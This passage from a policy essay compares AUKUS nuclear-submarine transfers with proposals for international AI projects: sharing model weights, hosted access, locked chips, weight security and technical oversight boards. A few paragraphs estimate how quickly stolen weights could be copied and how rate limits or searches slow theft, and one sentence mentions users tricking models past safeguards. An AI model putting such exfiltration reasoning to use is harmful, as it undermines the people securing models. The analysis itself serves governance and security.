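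This makes Australia's preparations easier, because crews and repair workers will have only one version to learn and the navy will need one set of spare parts. But Australia will get fewer years of service. The Congressional Research Service expected the first two boats to have 18 to 27 years left, compared with 33 for a new one. If the third boat is of similar age, Australia will get 6 to 15 fewer years of use from it than from a new one.

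### How an Australian sailor qualifies

Australians who will run a reactor take the same courses as American sailors. According to the US Navy, the first enlisted Australians began its nuclear training in October 2023. They first learned their trades, then studied how naval reactors work and how to operate and maintain them. In October 2024, twelve Australians, seven of them enlisted, graduated from the Nuclear Power School at Goose Creek, South Carolina.

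The next step was the nearby Nuclear Power Training Unit, which prepares people to run and maintain a ship's reactor. The first eight enlisted Australians and five more officers graduated in April 2025, according to Randall's *First Royal Australian Navy Enlisted Students Graduate Nuclear Power Training* (2025), written for the US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program. A sailor who started in October 2023 would have trained for about eighteen months before joining a submarine. Six Australian officers had finished earlier, according to Military Times' *Enlisted Australian sailors trained to use US nuclear attack subs* (2025), bringing the total to at least 19.

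The sailor then joins an American crew and learns the job at sea. Most of the crew do not run the reactor and take a shorter route. They start with an eight-week course at the American submarine school and then train in their own trade, according to EIN Presswire's *First Royal Australian Navy Sailors Graduate From Basic Enlisted Submarine School*.

Some Australians train in Britain instead. The Royal Navy (2024) announced that three officers passed the Nuclear Operator Course in July 2024 and went on to serve in Astute-class submarines.

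The training unit belongs to the American propulsion programme, so Naval Reactors is responsible for the standard Australians have to meet there. Rickover had less control over British training. Mountbatten would not let him choose which British officers to train, and Britain soon had its own prototype reactor for training crews. Australia has no such reactor, so its reactor operators must pass the American training to qualify, unless it sends people only to Britain.

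In June 2026 more than 200 Australian naval personnel were training or serving in the United States, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners take next steps towards Submarine Rotational Force-West* (2026). A Virginia-class boat typically has a crew of 132, so three boats need nearly 400 people at sea, plus more to replace those on leave, teaching or working ashore. Australia seems likely to have enough people for one crew by 2032. The senior posts will be harder to fill, because a captain or chief engineer needs years of experience as well as courses.

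Australia is also beginning to train people at home. In November 2026 it received more than a dozen training devices at HMAS Stirling, according to Naval Today's *Australia receives first Virginia-class submarine training systems under AUKUS* (2026). Installation should finish in 2027. The main device reproduces the station from which the crew steers the submarine, so it cannot replace training on a working reactor in South Carolina.

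### How a shipyard worker qualifies

Repair workers come from ASC, the government-owned company that maintains Australia's current diesel submarines. ASC sent its first 28 people to the Pearl Harbor naval shipyard in Hawaii in mid-2024. According to EIN Presswire's *Pearl Harbor Naval Shipyard and Intermediate Maintenance Facility Welcomes ASC Personnel*, the training covers radiological controls (the rules that limit radiation exposure), nuclear and ordinary engineering, and quality assurance. Its length depends on the worker's trade. Trainees split their time between classes and practical work, including repairs to American submarines in service.

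Qualified workers return to Australia to repair visiting American submarines under American supervision. In July 2023 the US Navy put the Pearl Harbor shipyard in charge of maintaining its submarines at HMAS Stirling. ASC's workers plan and carry out routine repairs that take weeks and do not need a dry dock, and Pearl Harbor's staff then certify the work.

The shipyard belongs to the Naval Sea Systems Command, another part of the US Navy, but any Australian who works on an American submarine's reactor must follow procedures that Naval Reactors has approved.

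The American and Australian governments give slightly different figures for the number of workers trained. In June 2026 the Australian Department of Defence counted more than 220 at Pearl Harbor and said more than ten had returned home since December. According to DVIDS's *Pacific Submarine Force Reestablishes Submarine Squadron 3*, an American military release from about the same time, some 20 civilians and 25 naval divers and support staff had finished training, and more than 230 others were still in it. The American figure for trainees may include naval personnel.

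The first maintenance period of this kind took place in November 2025, when a team from Pearl Harbor led the work on USS Vermont. The US Navy had never done this level of work on a Virginia-class submarine outside the United States. According to DVIDS's *AUKUS Submarine Maintenance Period Demonstrates Forward Sustainment in Australia*, the Navy needed a change in the law and the approval of Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, to do it.

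Most of the effort in such a job goes into preparing the pier, which must supply the submarine with electrical power, chilled water, compressed air and very pure water while its own systems are off. At Stirling, the Americans specified how pure the water had to be, and an Australian firm designed and built a mobile plant to make it. Australian industry can solve some problems by itself, at least where the Americans can state what they need without revealing reactor secrets.

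A year later more than 30 qualified Australian civilians worked on USS Colorado for 37 days, according to Naval Today's *US Navy's sub departs Australia after monthlong maintenance period* (2026). They inspected and repaired valves, and replaced pipe insulation and an anchor light. Most of this is ordinary ship repair, so it is weak evidence that Australians could look after a reactor by themselves. A full-scale demonstration in 2027 is to certify that local facilities and workers can support the visiting submarines.

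### The agency, the regulator and the builders

The Australian Submarine Agency manages the whole programme and is under pressure to get submarines into service on time, so Australia has assigned a separate body to check their nuclear safety.

The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator began work on 1 November 2025 under a 2024 Act. The Australian Department of Defence's *An AUKUS milestone* (2025) describes the regulator's role as giving independent assurance on nuclear safety and radiation protection. The regulator started with more than 70 trained staff, including some placed in the United States and Britain, according to Naval News' *AUKUS*.

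The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator issues licences, monitors the holders and investigates breaches. It explains in *Who we are* that it can ask a court to fine an offender or refer a case for criminal prosecution, which can lead to prison. Those it regulates include the government, government companies and their contractors. Its powers apply in designated zones and to activities involving an Australian nuclear-powered submarine.

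Australia's naval nuclear regulator already oversees work at HMAS Stirling. Shortly after it opened, it took over licences for maintenance services and low-level waste there from the civil nuclear regulator, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. An ASC worker repairing a visiting American submarine may therefore have to satisfy the Australian regulator about the facility and the Pearl Harbor shipyard about the repair.

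The regulator's independence is limited. The Australian Department of Finance's *Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator* lists it in the defence portfolio, although outside the Department of Defence. The minister responsible for it therefore also wants the submarines delivered on schedule. Few Australians have ever run a naval reactor, so the regulator will also have to learn from the American and British programmes whose designs and methods it is supposed to judge.

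ASC and the British firm BAE Systems are to build Australia's SSN-AUKUS boats at a new yard at Osborne, near Adelaide. Australian Naval Infrastructure, the government company responsible for the yard, has to get it licensed in stages, which lets the regulator raise objections before the builders finish the yard and start work on a reactor compartment. The company's *Nuclear-Powered Submarine Construction Yard Project* describes the first application, which is for the site.

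By July 2026 the government had committed A$8.5 billion to the yard, and about 1,100 people were working on the project, according to *Australia wzmacnia zaplecze AUKUS* on the Polish defence website Portal Obronny. Training for up to 1,000 people at a time is due to start there in early 2028.

Australia also needs somewhere to lift a submarine out of the water. It has chosen Leidos Gibbs and Cox Australia to produce an early design for a floating dock near Stirling. Australian ministerial papers call this docking capability a "critical pre-condition" for receiving the first Virginia-class boat, so a late dock could delay the sale even if the crew were ready.

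### Who will approve a repair after the sale

The regulator can decide whether an organisation is fit to do nuclear work, but the technical authority approves particular repairs. For American boats at Stirling, Naval Reactors is the technical authority for all reactor matters. Once the United States sells a boat, the office's responsibility for US Navy reactors no longer covers it. Any American power to approve repairs would then have to come from the terms of the sale, the AUKUS agreement or Australian consent.

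Suppose that in 2035 inspectors find a small crack beside a weld in the cooling circuit of an Australian Virginia-class boat. Before anyone could decide whether the boat can go to sea, engineers would need to know how much stress the pipe was designed to bear, how fast such cracks grow and whether other boats have had the same fault. The Americans have the design calculations and the records of a much larger fleet.

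Australia could always decide to keep the boat in port. To sail against Naval Reactors' advice, an Australian official would have to overrule the people who designed the reactor and explain the decision to the regulator, which few officials would do. The official might have the legal power to approve the repair, but in practice would probably depend on American advice.

Australia could reduce this dependence by gaining the right to the design calculations as well as the operating manuals. Rolls-Royce says Britain received the reasoning behind the S5W's design, which helped it make changes on its own. The United States can share such information with Australia but does not have to.

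For SSN-AUKUS, by contrast, Rolls-Royce will have the reactor calculations because it is the design authority for British naval reactors, and Australian engineers can take part in the programme from the start. Britain will also have the class in service a few years before Australia does, so faults may appear in British boats first and Australia may receive a tested remedy.

But if the cracked pipe were part of a system that used American technology, Rolls-Royce might need American permission to send Australia the relevant data. An Australian engineer could then have to wait for the US government to authorise advice from a British company.

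Dependence on Rolls-Royce also carries a risk of delay. The Congressional Research Service notes that a British review published in 2025 rated Britain's capacity to make reactor cores, including those for AUKUS, red, meaning that success appeared unachievable without changes. The review used data from March 2024, before the Unity contract, so that capacity may have improved.

### American conditions on the sale

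Congress authorised the sales in the AUKUS Submarine Transfer Authorization Act of December 2023. UA.News' *US warned of fleet reduction from submarine sales to Australia*, which summarises a Guardian article, reports that the President may transfer a submarine only if losing it would not worsen America's undersea capabilities, and that the United States faces no penalty if it transfers none. Australia could therefore meet every standard for crews, docks and regulation and still not receive a submarine.

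At the start of the 2026 financial year, the US Navy had 49 attack submarines against a goal of 66, and it expects to have 47 in 2030. These figures do not account for any sales to Australia.

American shipyards are also building too slowly. The Congressional Research Service gives these annual rates for the Virginia class:

| | Boats per year |
|---|---|
| Actual output since 2022 | About 1.1 to 1.2 |
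| Rate at which the Navy has generally ordered boats | 2.0 |
| Rate needed to replace boats sold to Australia as well | 2.33 |

Output has never reached two submarines a year. The Congressional Budget Office's *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs* (2026) found that a submarine now takes nine to ten years to build, compared with five or six in the 2000s. Congress spent about $9 billion on improving the industry between 2018 and mid-2025. A Navy official argued that the yards had improved but that the results would take years to appear because submarines take so long to build.

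Australia has promised $3 billion to the American submarine industry and about the same to the British one. By the end of 2025 it had paid the United States roughly $2 billion, and it is due to pay the rest at $100 million a year. One Australian newspaper described the December 2025 payment as non-refundable. In April 2026 the Pentagon used some of the money for a $197 million contract with Electric Boat for engineering and design work on the transfer, according to Calea Europeană's *AUKUS*.

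The Pentagon began a review of the plan in June 2025. President Trump publicly backed the sale in October, before the review had finished. In December officials said the review had found ways to put AUKUS on a stronger footing, but did not publish the details. The three defence ministers then promised to move "full steam ahead", in the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting* (2025). The Sydney Morning Herald reported that officials had to rewrite the review's first version to match Trump's enthusiasm. If so, the outcome shows that the President supported the plan, but is little evidence of whether Pentagon analysts thought it would work.

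Doubts returned in November 2026, when the Congressional Budget Office reported that the sales could leave the US Navy with fewer attack submarines until 2060. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, replied that the office was "wrong" and that production was "absolutely increasing", according to The Straits Times' *Australia criticises US Congressional Budget Office over AUKUS comments*. Mead had told the Senate in October that the build rate had risen by 10 per cent that year. But a Pentagon official and another source put the average at 1.1 boats a year in the September quarter, the same as before, according to Head Topics, which was apparently repeating an Australian newspaper report.

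Both claims could be true if Mead was measuring work done in the yards and the Pentagon official was counting finished boats. Even so, the US Navy does not expect to build two boats a year until 2032, when the first sale is due. It almost certainly will not have built a replacement by then.

This does not rule out a sale, because the law's test is about capability, not just the number of boats. Whoever is President in the early 2030s will make the decision. That President could justify a sale by arguing that repairs at Stirling keep more American submarines at sea and that Australian boats would help deter China, or could justify a refusal by citing the production figures.

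### Will Australia control its own submarines?

The Australian government describes its future submarines as "sovereign controlled and operated", but critics of the plan see a lasting dependence on Washington. Much of the disagreement arises because both sides use "sovereignty" to mean both commanding a submarine and being able to keep it running.

The government has the stronger case about who will command the submarines. Australia will own them, and Marles said in 2023 that it would not promise them for any American war with China. The strongest evidence comes from Americans who find this inconvenient, including the Congressional Budget Office, which pointed out that Australia will control its submarines and might not join a particular conflict.

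The Congressional Research Service has described an alternative to the sale in which the extra submarines would stay in the US Navy and operate from Australian bases. Australia would spend its money on other weapons, such as missiles and long-range bombers. One version would still let Australia build SSN-AUKUS later, while the other would leave submarine missions to the US Navy indefinitely. In both versions, the US government would decide whether the American submarines went to war.

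The American submarines at Stirling will remain under American command. The Australian Department of Defence says they come by invitation and "with full respect for Australian sovereignty", so Australia could in principle ask them to leave, but that would be hard while Australian sailors were learning aboard them and Australia was waiting for its own boats.

The critics are mostly right about upkeep, because Australia will need American or British help with serious reactor faults. Training Australians to American standards makes them better operators, but the AUKUS agreement still bans Australia from making submarine fuel and allows the suppliers to recall equipment after a breach.

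Peter Briggs, whose article the Congressional Research Service cites, thinks Australia should buy French Suffren-class submarines instead. Australia would then avoid the American production problem, but it would rely on France for reactor support and have to start training again with a different navy. Any country that buys a reactor it did not design will depend on another country, although France might have offered easier terms.

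Australia is most dependent on the United States before the submarines are delivered, because it is paying in advance, its sailors are in American schools, and the United States can still refuse to sell. The change to three used boats shows how hard it can be to tell who is making the decisions. Australian officials told parliament in June 2026 that Australia had preferred this option from the start, according to Head Topics' *Australia Preferred Secondhand Submarines Under Aukus, Officials Reveal*. James Paterson, the opposition's defence spokesman, suspected outside pressure and asked why the government had then accepted a different deal in 2023. The change also suits the United States, which will keep a new submarine it would otherwise have sold.

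After delivery, Australia would have more freedom. If it stayed out of an American war and the Americans stopped sending parts, its submarines could keep sailing until something broke that local workers could not repair. How long they could sail would depend on the spares already in Australia and what local firms could make. In August 2026 the Australian Submarine Agency invited companies to qualify for maintenance work on the Virginia class at Stirling for the first time, according to Shephard Media's *Australian industry programme builds pipeline for Virginia-class sustainment*.

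## What an international AI project could copy, and what it could not

Training sets an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A leading model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so governments that built one together would have to decide who could hold a copy. They could give partners both the model and the knowledge behind it, as the United States did with the S5W reactor it let Britain buy. Or they could let partners use the model without access to its weights, as Australia will use welded power units that it cannot open.

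### Proposals for a joint project

One of the most concrete plans is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought models the project on Intelsat, the international body that developed the first global satellite communications network. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

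Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, if that proved technically feasible, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Half the computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. These measures are meant to protect the partners from the United States, which Forethought worries might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI. AUKUS gives Australia no similar protection.

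The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or choosing a contractor would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' consent may be the more important safeguard, because the United States might be able to reach two-thirds of the votes alone. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but could not vote. If they bought all of these, the United States might hold 52 of every 77 voting shares, slightly more than two-thirds.

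Forethought suggests that the project contract with one or more private laboratories, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the laboratories would otherwise carry out. The project would own the resulting models. Members would ban the largest training runs elsewhere unless the project approved them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and Western companies. Belfield rejects CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a close model because its work has little military use and rival states can safely take part. He prefers the F-35 fighter programme, in which one American company leads subcontractors from several countries. Allies that paid more into the programme got more technology and earlier access. The US government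 would probably make the decisions in his AI partnership too, after consulting the other members.

Belfield describes two ways for partners to use the model. People in member countries could send requests over the internet, through an API, to a model running on the project's computers. Or the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. He compares the transfer to a central enrichment plant that sends reactor fuel to inspected power stations. To bring private laboratories into the partnership, chipmakers could sell it the newest chips first, and perhaps eventually sell them to nobody else.

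The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, published in January 2025, proposes that a European institution decide how widely to share each model based on how dangerous it is. The institution would publish the weights of its early models. It would license riskier ones to qualified firms in return for funding, and run the most dangerous ones itself. Member countries would control the institution, and companies would only advise.

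*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their resources so that they depend less on either. It leaves the founders to choose between licensing, central hosting and open release.

None of these plans takes Naval Reactors as its model. Belfield comes closest. He mentions AUKUS once, as a partnership in which allies have convinced the United States that they can protect secrets, and lists the American missiles on British submarines among his precedents. An older War on the Rocks essay, *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, recommends learning from Rickover's programme, but for AI inside the US Navy.

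### The British pattern: handing over weights and methods

To copy the British arrangement, the leading country would give a partner's national laboratory the finished weights of an AI model and teach the laboratory how to train one. The weights correspond to the reactor plant, and the training knowledge to the design reasoning that Rolls-Royce says it received. That knowledge includes which data and settings the engineers used and what they tried without success. AI companies protect it mainly as trade secrets rather than with patents, according to Abecassis and colleagues.

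A partner with only the weights might not be able to train a successor, but it could do more than the owner of a reactor without drawings, because it could fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new examples. This costs far less than the original training and can add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards. Belfield therefore wants someone, possibly a new international agency, to monitor the licensed companies for harmful fine-tuning and for copying. The 1958 agreement gave American officials no right to inspect Dreadnought's reactor, so an AI agreement would need stronger inspection rights.

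After sharing everything it had, the leading country could still withhold its next model, new chips and its engineers' advice, the same kind of power Rickover kept after 1963. It could also require its own consent before the partner passed the model to a third country, as the United States did with submarine technology. That rule would be harder to enforce for AI, because a laboratory could send a model's weights abroad in an afternoon, while Britain could not have sold a submarine to Canada without anyone noticing.

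The leading country could not reliably take back model weights it had shared. If it demanded that the partner delete them, the partner could show inspectors an empty server while keeping a copy elsewhere.

### The Australian pattern: hosted access or locked chips

Hosted access through an API is the simplest way to share a model without handing over its weights. The leading country can end the service within minutes, limit who uses it, and replace the model with a weaker one. It can usually read users' requests too. Abecassis and colleagues see these powers as reasons for other countries to build their own models. They warn that a foreign supplier could restrict or degrade the service, or copy sensitive data for economic or political advantage.

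Relying on a hosted AI model would leave a partner more dependent than Australia will be with its submarines, which could keep sailing for a while without American help. If the host withdrew its support, a government that had built its tax office or air defences around the model could lose the use of it the same day.

The closer counterpart to a welded power unit is a set of encrypted weights that work only on approved chips in the partner's own country. Belfield describes a chip with a small extra processor that regularly needs a signed electronic certificate from the other side. Without one, the chip slows down or stops. The longer each certificate lasted, the more independent the partner would be. A one-day certificate would be little different from hosted access, while a one-year certificate would give the partner time to find a replacement, much like the year's notice in the AUKUS agreement.

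The table compares what the leading country could still do under each arrangement, assuming that the locks worked.

| | Weights and training methods | Hosted access | Weights on locked chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Later models, new chips and advice | The whole service, immediately | The model, when the current certificate expires |
| Inspect | Only what the partner allows | Normally every request and answer | The chips and their software, without necessarily reading requests |
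| Take back | Nothing reliably | Nothing to return, because the weights never left | The chips, if the partner gives them up |

Under any of the three, the partner would keep the answers it had already received, along with any software or research based on them. It could also use a large collection of answers to train its own model. A sealed reactor does not leak technology in this way, because running one does not produce instructions for building another.

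Australia already has to consider how to get access to American AI. *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*, an article in The Strategist, reports that the Trump administration restricted new Anthropic models in mid-2026, claiming that users could trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and typical of leading models. The article argues that the restrictions are part of a wider trend towards treating such models as national assets that even trusted allies cannot share, and it recommends AUKUS as a basis for AI cooperation.

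AUKUS membership has not so far guaranteed access to American government computing. The US government's Genesis Mission gives American companies structured access, but Britain and Australia received no equivalent, according to a critical article in War on the Rocks.

The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* accepts some reliance on the United States, because Australia has few advantages in building frontier models and is unlikely to catch up. It argues that Australia should work on the terms of its access and invest in areas where it does better, such as critical minerals and data centres. Abecassis and colleagues would probably reply that good terms offer little protection if the supplier can change them. The restrictions of 2026 support that reply, but do not show that a group of smaller countries could build a competitive model.

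### Copying a model and delivering a reactor

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries ten billion bits a second. At full speed, it would copy the model in 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. If each weight took two bytes, the copy would take about 27 minutes.

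Dreadnought's reactor first ran about four years after the 1958 agreement, so American officials had many chances to stop or delay the transfer. A second plant would have required repeating much of the building, installation and training, whereas copying an AI model's weights costs almost nothing. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not know that someone has taken a copy.

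The operators of a data centre can slow a thief down by limiting outgoing traffic. At ten megabits a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, which would give the operators time to notice. Text answers are small, so the limit need not interfere much with a modest hosted service. But an employee could avoid the limit by carrying the model out on a pocket-sized drive, so guards and searches would matter as much as network rules.

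A reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought that a project with several countries might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could be enough to reject the idea. The objection is strong if every partner gets the weights, but weaker if partners get only hosted access, because adding partners then need not mean making more copies of the weights.

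### How secure weights and hardware locks are

RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for weights. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, but it would need the fourth or fifth to resist a determined state. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third. Some have tightened their security since. Abecassis and colleagues cite Anthropic, which introduced stricter protection with its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make weapons. Anthropic uses its own scale, so this does not show which RAND level it reached.

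*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to keep model weights from well-resourced states without government help. Such help would change how the laboratories work. Belfield describes windowless secure rooms, bans on personal devices, limits on foreign travel, and vetting that covers an employee's finances and private life. He expects these rules to slow research and make it harder to recruit and keep staff. The AUKUS security rules impose similar burdens, but on people who mostly expected them when they joined a navy or a defence company.

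Some proposals depend on hardware locks that still need development. Belfield puts the locks in the third phase of his plan for controlling chips, after a register of chips and random audits, because engineers still have to make them cheap, efficient and secure. Forethought likewise proposes splitting encrypted weights, but only if this is technically feasible.

The radiation inside a used reactor also makes it dangerous to examine, a defence that a chip lacks. A partner's engineers could safely study a locked chip in a laboratory for months, and one success might release the weights permanently. Abecassis and colleagues raise the related problem that whoever hosts the computers can exploit physical access to them, though they think better hardware security might eventually make this much harder.

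Until then, a leading country that wanted the kind of control the United States has under AUKUS would have to keep the weights within its borders. Belfield recommends putting the project's computers in the United States and making American national security agencies responsible for protecting them.

### Uranium and computing power

Belfield makes the best case for comparing AI with nuclear technology. Training a leading model takes huge, expensive and visible data centres, and very few companies can supply the equipment. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control, but only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. jhallard's blog post *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* similarly compares AI laboratories to heavy industry because they control land, buildings, gas turbines and grid connections.

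These arguments apply much better to training a model than to running a copy. The H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen could hold the one-terabyte model, and sixteen would leave some room for its working data. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 H100s, according to figures that Abecassis and colleagues use. Any of these governments could probably find enough chips to run a copied model for its own specialists, though serving a whole population would take far more.

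Training the next model would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, and the computers for it about $20.6 billion, though they warn that their method has significant limitations and cite some forecasts that are much higher. The United States could also make it hard for a partner to build a successor by refusing to sell it chips. In October 2025, the United States had about 1.08 million H100 equivalents, nearly fourteen times as many as the rest of the G7.

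A reactor also gradually consumes its uranium, but a partner can keep using the same chips, running one model this year and another the next. To know how a partner was using its chips, a supplier would have to monitor them continuously, whereas inspectors can account for a sealed reactor as a single item.

Control over the AI chip supply chain is also more widely shared than control over naval reactors. Australia cannot threaten to withhold anything essential to an American reactor. But the Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips. Forethought suggests that countries in the supply chain could threaten to withhold equipment if Washington excluded them from a joint project. Belfield is more doubtful, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence. The Dutch have more room to bargain, and even an unlikely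 threat might win them better terms than Australia got in 2024.

Belfield admits his proposals would make much less sense if companies found cheaper ways to train models or could easily spread training across many small sites. A comparable development is unlikely with uranium because of the physics of a small submarine core.

### How quickly the technology changes

Reactor designs change slowly. The British Core Z first ran almost ten years after Core A. If five AI laboratories each released two or three models a year, a new model would appear about once a month.

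Secrets therefore lose their value sooner. According to Abecassis and colleagues, models with published weights generally trail the best private ones by more than six months, although some trail by only about three months in particular abilities. Rickover kept newer reactor designs from Britain for decades, but a country that withheld an AI model might keep its lead for less than a year. The gap could widen again if governments stopped companies from publishing their best models.

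Withholding the next AI model would also hurt a partner sooner than the end of American help hurt Britain. Dreadnought remained a useful submarine for years after that help stopped, but an old AI model might become inadequate much faster, particularly in cyber defence, where attackers use newer ones. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that a model good enough for a task in isolation falls short when competitors have a stronger one. A country that handed over model weights but kept its lead would have more influence over its partner than the United States had over Britain after 1963, at least until the partner learned to train competitive models itself.

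The pace of AI development makes it harder to copy the rule that a technical authority must approve every important change. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a more practical version for an American government project. Technical teams would report every quarter, each time the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. A board of technical experts would have legal power to stop the project from training a new model or giving an existing one more access. Companies already use similar triggers. By her account, OpenAI retests its models each time effective computing power doubles, Anthropic when it quadruples, and Google DeepMind when it grows sixfold.

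### Contractors with other customers

Rickover's contractors had almost no other buyer for submarine reactors, whereas AI companies sell to businesses and the public all over the world, so an AI company might give up a government contract rather than make costly changes. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of the company's AI raised the question of whether governments would let such companies remain private. Rickover's office had no comparable problem with Westinghouse, which had agreed to build reactors for warships.

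Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, which is partly why it uses Intelsat as its model and considers the wartime atomic bomb project and CERN poor guides. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2025 to leave AGI with private corporations, with governments setting the rules and people in many countries holding shares. He considers this more practical than a government project, especially if AGI arrives soon. But shareholders in other countries would receive part of the profits, not necessarily access to the model.

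A government can still control a company without being its main customer. The American restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026, for example, relied on state power rather than a purchase. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, a US law on supplies for national defence, appears to let the President direct scarce computing equipment to a government project. This could prevent large private training runs without nationalising any company, though lawyers dispute how far the law goes. Such methods can stop a company from doing something, but they are less useful for the detailed questioning that made Rickover's office effective, which requires engineers who understand the answers.

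### Technical staff in government

Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* attributes much of the American programme's success to the technical competence and authority of Rickover's office. It adds that the US Navy has built at least one small reactor every year since the 1950s, so its engineers have never had to start again after a long break.

The American government has no equivalent office for AI. The nearest is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests leading models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make these tests compulsory before a company releases a model. CAISI still could not block a release under this proposal, and a company could go ahead if the tests were not finished by the deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough people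 and equipment to test every model in time. Naval Reactors has no such deadline, and a submarine cannot proceed until the office is satisfied.

Britain managed with fewer naval reactor specialists in government, but it could call on outside assessors from the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examines relies on private AI assessors, most of whom would have to start from scratch. The Institute suggests that government staff might do the job faster, because there are only about five leading laboratories. Rickover ran seventeen field offices, so covering about five laboratories is manageable if the government can recruit people who could otherwise work for them.
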